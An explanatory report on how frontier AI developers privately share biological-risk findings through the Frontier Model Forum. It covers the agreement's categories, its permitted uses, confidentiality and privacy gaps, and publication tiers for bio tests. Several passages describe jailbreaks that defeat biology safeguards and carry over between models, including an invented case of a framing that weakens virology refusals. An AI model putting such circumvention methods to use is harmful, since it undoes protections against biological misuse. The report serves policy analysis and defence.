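# Confidential sharing of biological threat information among frontier AI developers

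## Why AI developers share biological risk findings in private

Frontier AI developers are companies that build general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available. By testing and running these models, they learn how a model might help someone cause biological harm, but they publish only part of what they learn. Since March 2025, six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have had a voluntary agreement to share some of their unpublished findings with one another in confidence. They made the agreement through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF, or the Forum), an industry-funded non-profit that four of the six founded in July 2023. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, as well as advanced cyberattacks.

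The text of the agreement is not public. Outsiders know about it from the Forum's announcements, a policy brief and its director's testimony to Congress, all of which come from the Forum, which runs the channel.

### What a developer learns

Much of this information comes from testing models before release. Staff and outside specialists try to get a new model to give dangerous help, which the industry calls red-teaming. The company may also run an uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Safety teams need the results to learn which parts of a harmful project the model could help with, and how much, but attackers would want the same information.

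Developers learn more about a model's biological risks after releasing it to the public. Companies protect a model with safeguards, measures that stop or detect misuse, such as training it to refuse, filtering its answers or monitoring accounts. Users find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and monitoring reveals suspicious accounts. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed it had caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using its Claude models for potentially dangerous biological research. The headline is stronger than the article's own summary. This matters because a company can see the questions and the account but has to infer the purpose, and a good deal of legitimate biology looks alarming when judged on that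 information alone.

Then there are the failures that hurt nobody. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers report these too, to governments, to independent experts and to each other. Their list takes in test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, near misses, and occasions when a company's own procedures did not work. Public databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute, in their view, because those databases record harm that has already happened and do not track vulnerabilities or near misses. (Google DeepMind employed some of the paper's contributors, so the proposal comes partly from inside the industry it describes.)

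How much this matters depends on what the models can do. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review from autumn 2026, notes that Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. In its September 2026 system card, the test report that accompanies a release, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of the next level, at which a model could substitute for rare experts. MCNAIR urged Anthropic to build new tests for that level with outside parties and to have independent assessors examine the risk. Two months later, Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The two products are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations must apply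 for access to Mythos. A jailbreak that defeated Fable's biology safeguards would therefore give the public something close to the restricted version.

### Why a rival would want to know

When a company closes an account, the user can easily switch to another company's capable model, where they appear as a new customer with no history. If the first company shares what it noticed, such as the pattern of questions or how the user disguised them, the second can look for the same thing. This is an inference from how easily people switch between services, and the Forum's public statements don't quantify the problem. The inference is strong, though, and banks and email providers face the same problem.

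Developers train their models by broadly similar methods, so a trick that gets past one company's refusal training has a fair chance of getting past another's. The Frontier Model Forum was acting on this idea before it had an information-sharing agreement. In *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (28 March 2025), the Forum reported that it had already tried out briefings on Anthropic's work on jailbreaks and on OpenAI's reports about malicious users, and had helped notify researchers at other firms. The briefings show that rivals found one another's findings relevant. Because both drew on material the companies had published, they are weaker evidence of whether a company will share something it wants to keep confidential.

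Kolt and colleagues point out that a developer that learns of a new dangerous capability in a competitor's model can revise its own safety thresholds, emergency plans or customer screening. For example, if one company finds in testing that a model of a certain strength gives untrained people real help with a dangerous task, every company about to release a model of similar strength has a reason to run that test first.

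Competition, however, discourages these firms from sharing. Reporting that a safeguard failed means admitting a defect to the rivals best placed to profit from it, and a company that keeps silent can still benefit from what others disclose. Kolt and colleagues address this free-rider problem with reciprocity, so that only developers that contribute information receive any. They would also have companies share details of how they train their models only with governments. They concede that safety information is hard to separate from commercially sensitive information, since a technique for making a model behave well is both a safety measure and a commercial asset.

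In its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum emphasizes trust. It describes information sharing as proactive and two-way, and warns that sharing loses its value once participants fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive edge. This argument for confidentiality is self-interested, though it may still be right. It is not specific to biology, and the case for keeping biological findings out of public view is older and has a different origin.

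### Between publishing and silence

The case for sharing these findings privately uses the term "information hazard", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes misinformation. The paper distinguishes several ways this harm can occur. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea can also be dangerous without data, because knowing that something is possible may be all a capable person needs.

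An attention hazard is the danger that pointing to facts that are already public will help someone do harm. A person who wants to do harm has to search through a huge number of possible methods, most of which would work poorly. A defender who announces which possibility is the most worrying does part of that search for them. Bostrom concludes that the better defenders become at identifying their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their findings are to an adversary.

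Findings about AI models fit these categories easily. A working jailbreak is close to dangerous data because anyone can copy it. A statement that a model gives unusually good help at one stage of a weapons project contains no instructions, but a reader can learn from it which model to use and for which stage. The Frontier Model Forum has adopted the same terms. *AI-Bio Workstream*, the Forum's page on its biology work, warns that publications about AI and the creation of biological threats can introduce both kinds of hazard, and promises to publish only after domain experts have reviewed the material.

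*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes two cases in which attention to biological weapons encouraged others to pursue them. When Western powers publicly renounced these weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that they thought the weapons useful, and built its own. Al-Qaeda later started a biological programme because American officials seemed so worried about bioterrorism. These cases show that attention can do harm even when no technical detail is shared, but two cases are too few to show how common the effect is, and both depend on interpreting the motives of secretive organisations. As a similar precaution, one paragraph on hazardous work in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* deliberately has no citations, on the grounds that each new link to a public hazard makes the details a little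 easier to find.

Complete secrecy can also do harm. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who discovers a secret infers that it is worth having. Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which withholding information hindered research. In 2013 researchers reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They kept its genetic sequence out of public databases, and a journal agreed to this because no treatment existed. The decision also excluded most of the laboratories that might have developed one. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the earlier findings, including the one about antitoxins, so the secrecy had helped to prolong a mistaken alarm.

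Lewis and colleagues conclude that the question should be which form of disclosure helps defenders most relative to attackers, rather than whether to favor openness or secrecy. The answer depends on who the attackers are. A few highly skilled adversaries will probably discover an easy fact for themselves, so publishing it adds little risk. But if there are many unskilled attackers, even an easy fact is worth guarding, because they may never discover it on their own. AI companies worry a good deal about unskilled attackers, since a model that helps beginners adds most to the number of possible attackers. On this reasoning, they have more reason to keep findings private than a specialist laboratory whose work only experts could misuse.

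The remaining option is disclosure to a limited audience. Lewis and colleagues suggest checking who gains access to particular information, and call for more options between full transparency and full secrecy. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) describes possible options for biological research, including repositories that release risky data or code only to approved users, and software interfaces that let people use a tool without holding a copy of it. One precedent it cites is OpenAI's decision to limit access to its GPT-3 language model while it assessed the risks. The paper also acknowledges that access controls may obstruct honest researchers without stopping dishonest ones, and that a rule that trusts people with an established record will favour institutions that already have one.

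This literature discusses sharing findings with vetted researchers, peer reviewers and the makers of countermeasures, but none of it names competing companies as the natural audience. The case for including competitors is that only the company that runs an AI model can repair its safeguards. That is a good reason to tell other developers, but not to tell only them. The botulinum episode suggests why wider sharing matters, since it took laboratories outside the original group to find the error. The Forum's own scheme for biological test results allows sharing beyond developers, with one tier for the public, another for trusted expert networks and a third for what a company keeps to itself.

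### How the channel came about

Several AI developers first promised to share risk information in July 2023, when they publicly accepted the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The second commitment was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and "attempts to circumvent safeguards". To do this, each company would "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards, which companies could also use to share information about emerging threats.

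The opening principles of the same document call on companies to assess biological and other risks and to make the results public. The sixth commitment is narrower. It requires companies to report their safety evaluations, but to include those for dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The document doesn't define "responsible", so the decision was left to the companies.

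On 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum and gave it the task to "establish trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information among companies, governments and relevant stakeholders" on AI safety and risks (Anthropic, 2023). The founders said they would follow the practice of responsible disclosure in cybersecurity, where someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before making it public. The comparison fits jailbreaks well but dangerous biological capabilities less so, because a company cannot patch what a model has made known about a pathogen, and publication may never become safe.

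By mid-2024 the companies had twice promised to work towards sharing information, but neither text obliged any of them to share a particular fact with anyone. The Frontier Model Forum announced on 20 May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined, bringing it to its present six members. The next day, the governments hosting an international AI summit in Seoul released new promises from sixteen organisations, including those six. On sharing between companies, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) says only that signatories will continue "to work toward information sharing", without specifying what they will share or with whom. It is firmer about sharing with governments, saying in its seventh paragraph that companies should give trusted actors, including their home governments, "more detailed information which cannot be shared publicly",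 as appropriate.

The Frontier Model Forum says that it spent the year before the announcement of 28 March 2025 working with its members' experts and lawyers to decide what the firms would share and to put legal protections in place. Rivals need these protections before they exchange confidential information. The Forum was already working on biology in other ways. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* describes bi-monthly meetings at which company specialists and outside biosafety experts discussed threat models (descriptions of who might cause harm, by what route and with what help from a model), tests and safeguards. Those meetings contributed to published briefs, while the new agreement was for information the companies would not publish.

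All the member firms signed the agreement, which covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", meaning model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example through CBRN weapons. According to the announcement, only member firms would take part for the time being, which also made the agreement narrower than the 2023 mandate. Governments and other "relevant stakeholders" were still excluded in May 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum called the exchange among its members a first step and said it was exploring appropriate sharing with government partners and working to bring in other frontier developers. Ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories, including xAI and Mistral AI, had promised to work towards information sharing but did not belong to the Forum.

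## What the 2025 agreement covers and how it protects confidential material

According to the Frontier Model Forum's brief of 12 May 2026, anything a firm shares under the 2025 agreement must relate to vulnerabilities, threats or capabilities of concern. The definitions of these three categories have hardly changed since March 2025, and the Forum's standing page on the agreement, *FMF Information Sharing*, repeats them almost word for word. This stability suggests that the published definitions follow the contract closely, but contracts usually attach exceptions to their definitions, and the public summaries give none.

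*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, calls the arrangement a "voluntary information sharing side agreement". "Side agreement" suggests a contract separate from the terms of membership, so a company could perhaps belong to the Forum without signing it. The Forum also told a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in May 2026 that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting, the formal notices that a law may require a company to send to an authority.

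### The three categories, applied to biology

Vulnerabilities are flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (inputs built to make a model err) and data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from). Biological findings fit this category because a jailbreak counts whatever the subject of the question. A weakness that nobody has yet exploited also counts, such as a filter that catches dangerous biology questions in English but misses them in another language. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update of February 2026, includes "artifacts" as well as information in its examples. A company may therefore share the jailbreak itself rather than only a description, which would leave the recipient guessing.

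The published definition concerns flaws in models, so failures in a company's procedures fit it less well. For example, a company might release a model before finishing its biology tests, with no harm resulting. Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to report such episodes to one another, and the Frontier Model Forum itself argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better than compulsory reporting does.

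Only one of the three definitions, that of capabilities of concern, mentions biology. Its examples are abilities related to developing CBRN threats, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy. An uplift study in which beginners did much better at a dangerous task would fall under this definition, even if no customer had ever tried the task. A study that found no benefit is harder to classify because it shows no dangerous capability to report, although a rival planning the same study would want to know the result. Such results probably still qualify, since information need only "relate to" a category.

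The Forum describes the agreement as concerning risks unique to frontier AI, which means general-purpose models. Specialised biological software, such as a program that only designs proteins, would seem to fall outside it. A general-purpose model that operates such a program is harder to exclude, because the combined ability comes partly from the general-purpose model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists a July 2026 brief on this combination, so the Forum is at least studying it.

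"Threats" is the category that fits biology worst. The Frontier Model Forum's definition covers "threats directed to the unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models", so it concerns threats to the model. The Forum's February 2026 update described these more plainly as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, and the May brief returned to the older wording. Under either version, someone planning a biological attack counts as a threat only if he tries to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it.

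Someone who steals a scientist's login to reach a restricted model has gained unauthorised access. Someone who opens an ordinary account and disguises his questions to get past the model's refusals is manipulating it. But a third person might pay for an account, ask a long series of innocent-looking questions and receive answers that the model was right to give. He may be the most careful planner of the three, yet he has neither broken in nor tricked the model, at least in the ordinary sense of those words.

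The agreement can arguably be read more widely. The Forum's examples of threats include "potential threat actors", without further limit, and its list of permitted uses includes detecting "potential misuse". A lawyer could also say that using a model to plan an attack is unauthorised because it breaches the company's terms of service. However, the May brief calls the agreement's scope deliberately narrow, and a cautious company will often withhold information if it is unsure whether it may share it. The member firms have reason to be cautious. Meserole says in a transcript published in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, that the Forum has taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law".

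Meserole was speaking of distillation, the training of one model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation by a rival using fake accounts fits the definition of a threat fairly well. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* relays a Bloomberg report that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have used the Forum to exchange information about distillation, and describes their motive as protecting a commercial edge. Meserole's concern, which can also be valid, is that a copied model acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. Still, it is odd that the definition fits someone copying a model better than it fits a patient user planning biological harm.

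The gap matters more for sharing information about people than about techniques. A company that catches the patient user can probably share the pattern of his questions as a weakness in its monitoring, or share the finding that its model gives real help when someone asks in small pieces. His identity is harder to fit into either category, but another developer would need it, or some trace of his account, to recognise him if he signed up there. Making that possible is one of the main reasons for having a channel.

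### Nine permitted uses

The Frontier Model Forum says the agreement also restricts recipients' use of the information to defined categories, and the Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine. The biological examples in the right-hand column below are invented.

| Permitted use | What the use covers | How it might apply to biology |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Better detection systems, and intelligence such as profiles of attackers | Learning to recognise a disguise that people have used for dangerous questions |
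| Safe development of models | Safety-specific development practices, including artificial training data that fills known gaps | Training a model to refuse questions in that disguise |
| Incident response | Procedures and countermeasures prepared for particular threats | Deciding in advance who reviews an alarming account |
| Model evaluations | Benchmarks and red-teaming that identify and reduce safety risks | Adding a test that another firm found revealing |
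| Safeguards | Defences against known attack methods | Adjusting the filter on biology answers |
| Safety research | Research that promotes responsible development and enables independent evaluation | Studying why one jailbreak works on several models |
| Safety guidance development | Internal policies, governance and compliance procedures | Revising the rule for when a model needs stronger protection |
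| Monitoring and detection systems | Spotting anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse | Flagging accounts whose questions follow a reported pattern |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing gaps in the recipient's own systems | Trying a reported jailbreak on one's own model |

The nine uses overlap considerably. Testing a reported jailbreak could count as an evaluation, a vulnerability assessment or work on safeguards, and the choice would make no difference. Most of the descriptions include some form of the restriction that the use must serve only safety and security. The description of safety research is the loosest because it states a purpose without "only" or "limited to".

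Listing the permitted uses protects the sender from a recipient that is also a competitor. An ordinary promise of secrecy would stop the recipient from passing information on, but the recipient could still profit from it privately. The list also saves the sender from having to predict every way in which a rival might exploit a report, because any use not listed is forbidden by default. On that reading, a recipient may not use a report to design a product feature, win over a customer or guess when the sender will release its next model. These examples are inferences from the permitted uses, since the Forum has not published a list of forbidden ones.

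The limit is weak because the sender cannot see how the recipient uses the material, and an engineer who has read how a rival's filter works cannot forget it when designing a product a year later. Companies in other fields often handle this by restricting who reads the material. The May brief comes close to describing such a practice, saying that the agreement brings together the teams working directly on technical solutions. But it does not say that those people must stay away from product development, and at an AI company the staff who train a model to refuse dangerous requests may work closely with the staff who train it to be useful.

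The Forum has published no penalties for a breach. However, the firms deal with one another repeatedly, and one that exploited a report could expect to receive fewer in future. This gives firms a real incentive to comply, but only if the other firms would find out about a breach.

The list of nine uses also omits passing information on for good reasons, such as to warn a government agency, tell the police or publish a finding. The entry on safety research may allow a firm to give material to independent evaluators, since it refers to enabling their work. Apart from that, a company that learned of a serious biological danger from a competitor's report might need the competitor's consent before warning anyone. Confidentiality contracts commonly allow disclosures required by law, and this one may well do so too.

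### Trade secrets, users' data and hazardous details

A report about a failed safeguard reveals something about how the safeguard works. It may show which signals a filter looks for, how the company trained the model to refuse, or how long a repair took. Much of this could be a trade secret, which US law protects only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Sending it to five competitors without a contract could put that protection at risk. The agreement makes sharing much safer legally because it puts recipients under a duty of confidence.

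The Frontier Model Forum says in its May brief that its "legal and technical architecture" allows candid exchange while protecting intellectual property and keeping the firms within antitrust law. In its February update, it claims that the exchange has been secure and confidential. Neither document explains the architecture. The Forum mentions "protocols and policies" without describing them, and it does not mention encryption or say who holds the material or how many people at each firm may open it.

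In its public accounts of the agreement, the Forum lists intellectual property and antitrust law as things to protect, but does not mention users' privacy. The omission matters most for the "threats" category, because information about a suspected attacker may include a name, an email address, payment details or the text of private conversations. Even a technical indicator such as an internet address can help identify a person. If a customer's biology questions alarmed one company, five others could receive his details, even if he were a vaccine researcher with an unusual project. They could then turn him away, probably without his ever learning why.

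The firms may have a strict, unpublished rule on sharing personal details. Congress set a precedent in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange information about cyberattacks. The act required them to remove personal details they knew to be unrelated to the threat. Such a rule would suit jailbreaks, which a company can describe without saying who used them. It would give less guidance on reports about a suspected biological attacker, whose identity may be the most relevant detail.

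Hazardous biological details need protection from the channel's own users. A collection of working jailbreaks from several companies is more dangerous than any single jailbreak, and a thief would need to break in only once. Each additional reader also adds some risk. Contractual limits on use help little, because someone willing to steal dangerous information will not worry about breaking a contract. It is safer to leave the dangerous details out. A company can usually report which kind of question got through without including the model's answer.

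The Forum has some experience handling such material. Its annual report describes about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which the company Nemesys Insights produced with a grant from the AI Safety Fund, a research fund the Forum now manages. According to the report, the prompts would not be published before an information-hazard review. The Forum has not said whether anyone carries out a similar review before a firm shares biological material through the confidential channel.

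It is also unclear how much of the shared material the Forum itself sees. In February it said it had drawn on the agreement to develop resources against dual-use prompts, questions that can serve harmless or harmful purposes, in biology and cybersecurity. In May it spoke of using its infrastructure to "host and distribute" safety tools. Both statements suggest that its staff handle at least some of the shared material. If so, the safety of the channel depends partly on a small organisation, with operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year. Representatives of the member firms make up its board.

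### One jailbreak, followed through the rules

Suppose a member firm called Alder is testing a model already on sale and finds that framing a request in a certain way weakens the model's refusals on virology questions. Alder and everything that follows are invented.

The finding is a vulnerability, but Alder does not yet know how serious it is, because a model that stops refusing may still give poor answers. Alder could check the quality of the answers with the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. The non-profit SecureBio built the test, also with support from the AI Safety Fund. If the jailbroken model does well, Alder also has a capability of concern to report. Otherwise, the jailbreak is still worth fixing, but less urgently.

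Alder would have no common scale for expressing the danger. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* set one out for cyberattacks. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how wide a range of capabilities it opens, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likened the system to CVSS, the standard method for scoring software flaws. Alder could ask the same four questions about virology, but the framework covers only cyber threats.

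Now Alder has to decide whether to tell anyone. No published term obliges it to, and it could repair its own model and say nothing. If it shares, it must choose between a short warning about the type of framing and the exact text of the jailbreak. The text is more useful to the recipients, who can test it at once, but more dangerous if it leaks. A sensible package would contain the framing and some harmless questions that show whether it works. Alder can keep the virology answers to itself, since nobody needs them to repair their models.

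Timing is also a problem. If Alder reports before fixing its own model, five competitors will know how to defeat a product still on sale, but if it waits, the competitors' models may remain exposed for weeks. Software companies have long faced this problem and often agree on a deadline for disclosure. The Forum has not published one for its members.

The report goes to the other member firms, or perhaps only some of them. Meserole told the House hearing that the mechanism is multilateral, but it is not public whether a sender may leave out a particular competitor. Safety staff at one recipient, Birch, try the jailbreak on Birch's own model and find that it partly works. They write artificial examples of the framing, train the model to refuse them, add the jailbreak to the tests for future models and start watching for accounts that use it. All of these steps are well within the nine uses.

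Birch's sales staff may not tell a hospital that Alder's model is unsafe. Birch also may not run the jailbreak on Alder's product, collect the answers and train a model on them. Neither action is on the list of permitted uses, and the second would be the kind of copying that the member firms complain about.

A harder case arises if Birch sells its model to drug companies whose virologists complain that it refuses legitimate questions. Alder's report shows where refusals tend to be crude, and Birch uses it to make the model refuse more dangerous requests and fewer legitimate ones. This improves safety, but it also gives Birch's customers what they have been asking for. The phrase "for safety and security purposes only" leaves unclear whether such a mixed purpose is allowed. The agreement can hardly forbid all such uses, since almost any change to a safeguard makes the product better or worse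 for somebody. But if it allows them, the limit on use protects Alder's commercial interests less than the wording suggests.

If Alder discovered the jailbreak by watching a customer use it, the report could include details about the customer as well as the method, because someone who has manipulated a model counts as a threat. Birch needs only the method to repair its model, but it needs the customer's details to tell whether the same person is now one of its own customers. No public rule covers whether Alder may send those details.

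A seventh developer outside the Forum would receive no reports through the channel. Alder could presumably still warn it directly, because the finding is Alder's own and the published limits bind recipients. Birch probably could not, because the nine permitted uses do not include passing a report to an outsider.

### Who is outside

The companies outside include xAI, the Chinese developers and most of those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A lack of technical ability does not explain all of these absences. For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a "frontier" model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company can trail the leaders by some months and still qualify. At the hearing in June 2026, Meserole estimated that leading foreign models were about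 four to six months behind leading American ones, down from 12 to 18. By that estimate, the best Chinese developers would pass the Forum's technical test.

They would also have to meet its other conditions. A 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a firm to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks and to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. The firm must have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and must support outside research and testing. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help fund its work for at least three years.

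Several companies outside the Forum meet at least part of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies as of December 2025. Six belonged to the Forum, and the other six were xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic. A published policy does not prove that a company follows it or wants to join the Forum. Still, these six have publicly accepted that their models could become dangerous, and xAI in particular offers a general-purpose model that a user might turn to after another company closes their account.

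No Chinese company appeared on METR's list, and the obstacles to including one go beyond paperwork. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what export-control laws allow companies to share, so even the current members are unsure how those laws apply to them. His testimony also treated foreign rivals' copying of American models as a security threat. Members would find it hard to invite Chinese developers into a channel that carries warnings about them. Yet biological risk does not depend on where a model comes from, and someone turned away by six American companies can download a Chinese model instead.

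A report about a jailbreak comes too late for an open-weight model that has already been released, because the developer cannot fix the copies people have downloaded or see what they ask the model. A report about a capability of concern could be much more useful, because it might lead the developer to run an extra test before release or withhold the weights. This applies to some members as well as outsiders, since members including Meta have released open-weight models.

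In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. Such a pilot could include firms that do not want to join the Forum or do not meet all its conditions. There is no public sign that the pilot has begun, though a confidential trial could start without an announcement. As of September 2026, the Forum's publications page listed nothing about the agreement later than the May brief. The Forum's November post on rating cyber jailbreaks announced neither a pilot nor a new member. It quoted people from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI but nobody from Meta, which is not evidence that Meta has left. On the public record, there are still six members.

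In July 2026, Nvidia launched a separate alliance with Microsoft, IBM and Dell to build open tools for defence, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not join (Sweezy, 2026, *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the three companies' plan for a new safety standards body, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. Neither report indicates that these groups will handle confidential biological findings, so they do not fill the gap left by the Forum's membership.

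### What is not public

The case for keeping biological findings secret does not extend very far to the rules for sharing them. A clause about deleting old files or settling disputes tells an attacker nothing about a pathogen. The firms may have ordinary legal reasons for keeping their contract private, and some security arrangements are safer undisclosed. As things stand, the missing terms include:

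- The text of the agreement, including any exceptions to the three categories and the nine uses.
- Any duty to share, even for the most serious findings, and any rule that a firm must contribute in order to receive.
- Penalties for misusing or leaking information, and who decides whether a breach has occurred.
- Retention rules: how long recipients may keep a jailbreak or a test result, and whether they must delete it once they have made their repairs.
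- What happens to shared material when a company leaves the Forum.
- Whether a sender can choose its recipients, delay delivery or attach stricter conditions to a hazardous item.
- Who may open the material at each firm and at the Forum, and whether those people must stay out of product work.
- The treatment of users' personal data, including whether a company that shares a suspicion must later correct it if it proves wrong.
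- When a recipient may pass information to a government, an outside evaluator or a company that is not a member.
- The terms that non-members would have to accept in the planned pilot.

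## Which biological test results are published, shared with trusted experts or kept private

The 2025 agreement governs what member firms may tell one another. On 18 March 2025, ten days before announcing it, the Frontier Model Forum published separate advice on who should learn the results of a biological test. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sets out three audiences: the public, trusted networks of experts, and the few parties who need the information to act on it. The tiers apply to pieces of information rather than whole studies, so a company that followed the advice would normally divide the information in each study among the three tiers.

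The tiers are recommendations that the Forum drew from discussions among experts and presents as its member firms' preliminary thinking. It acknowledges in a footnote that people may disagree about where an item belongs.

### Three audiences for one test

The advice covers uplift studies, red-teaming and benchmarks (fixed sets of questions used to compare models). The table shows the default audience for each item. Items in the right-hand column may go to a different audience, usually a smaller one, if the result is alarming.

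| Audience | Items with a settled place | Items that depend on the result |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Research question; scientific field; outline of the method; full methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of participants; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| Trusted networks | In-depth methods | Full threat models; detailed analysis and interpretation; techniques for enhancing the model |
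| Those who must act | Training data; private datasets | Specific vulnerabilities in a model |

The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to share test results with a wider audience only when they are highly confident that doing so will not create an information or attention hazard.

For a private benchmark, a company should still publish the model's accuracy, an overall risk level and one example question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. For a study with human participants, it should publicly report their training in biology, their experience with the model and how well they performed. The Forum also expects companies to admit weaknesses, such as a sample too small to support firm conclusions.

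Trusted networks may include government agencies, researchers, key vendors, third-party facilitators and other AI developers. They can see the full threat model and the detailed method, although the Forum would keep threat models mostly private where the potential harm is very great. The Forum would also share the detailed methods of uplift studies only with trusted networks or keep them private, a stricter approach than it takes to public benchmarks.

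The Frontier Model Forum doesn't say what makes someone trusted or who decides. The 2025 agreement covers only six companies, so a university virologist would have to receive the information by some other route. In February 2026 the Forum said it aimed to build further channels between industry, governments and others "as needed".

The smallest audience consists of the developer, the company that offers the model to users, the evaluator and, where appropriate, national security agencies. Only they should see the training data that made a model better at a biology benchmark, though a developer may announce that it left out some material, such as virology. Private test datasets should also stay within this group, but the Forum sees some value in companies sharing them with other evaluators through trusted networks, such as the Forum itself. Companies can then compare their models on the same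 test.

Nemesys Insights, the company behind the bacterial prompts that the AI Safety Fund paid for, has made a similar split in practice. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) divides a bacterial attack into 9 categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks, developed with help from ten biosecurity experts. The company published the categories and elements, which it judged no more revealing than the existing literature, along with a few sample tasks. It restricted the full, ordered list of tasks to vetted users because the list might serve as a blueprint. Much of the hazard came from having the whole list in order, which a scheme that classifies items one at a time can easily miss.

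In the same paper, Ackerman and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which frontier models gave a great deal of operational help in a biological attack scenario. Non-disclosure obligations and security concerns prevent them from describing the experiments or attributing them to anyone. This secrecy leaves outside readers with no way to check a striking claim.

### How the result changes the audience

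A company would ordinarily name the models it tested. If one of them is unusually good at producing harmful information and has poor safeguards, naming it shows attackers which model to use. The Frontier Model Forum's advice is not quite consistent. It recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, because outside security experts could then help to fix the problem. Elsewhere it advises against publishing the name if the model has an exploitable flaw that could significantly increase biological risk. Both recommendations apply to a publicly available model with such a flaw. The precautionary approach behind the tiers suggests withholding the name, at least until the developer has a fix.

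The Forum also reports that some experts would publish more of all kinds of test information when a company makes an "inability safety claim", which means arguing that a model is safe because it lacks some dangerous ability. They argue that outsiders need the details to check the claim, and that the details should reveal less because the test found no dangerous ability.

This is a good argument, but it partly assumes that the company tested the model well, which a reviewer would want to check. If the testing was poor, the model may have the ability after all, and the details may be more sensitive than the company thought. But that possibility is also a strong reason to let outsiders examine the test, because attackers can try a released model themselves.

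Publishing less detail when results are alarming also skews the public record. Readers see reassuring studies in detail and alarming ones only in outline, so a researcher designing a new test learns most from tests that found nothing alarming. The Forum doesn't discuss this effect, which is hard to avoid entirely. Sharing the details with enough outside researchers through a trusted network would reduce it.

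The Forum suggests that a company may share specific vulnerabilities more widely once it has patched them, or after a preset time such as 12 months. However, a patch can't reach copies of an open-weight model that have already been downloaded.

Another problem is that the 12-month limit may pass before a flaw is fixed. Elsewhere in the same document, the Forum advises against publishing findings that point to an exploitable flaw until someone has fixed it. However, a deadline does stop a company from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it. The Forum suggests no release date for threat models or for the methods of uplift studies.

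### An uplift study, divided up

Suppose a company called Cedar wants to know whether its new model helps untrained people with dangerous laboratory work. Cedar and its numbers are invented. Cedar runs a study in which one group uses the model and a comparison group uses existing tools such as internet search. The Frontier Model Forum described this design in a December 2024 taxonomy of biological tests.

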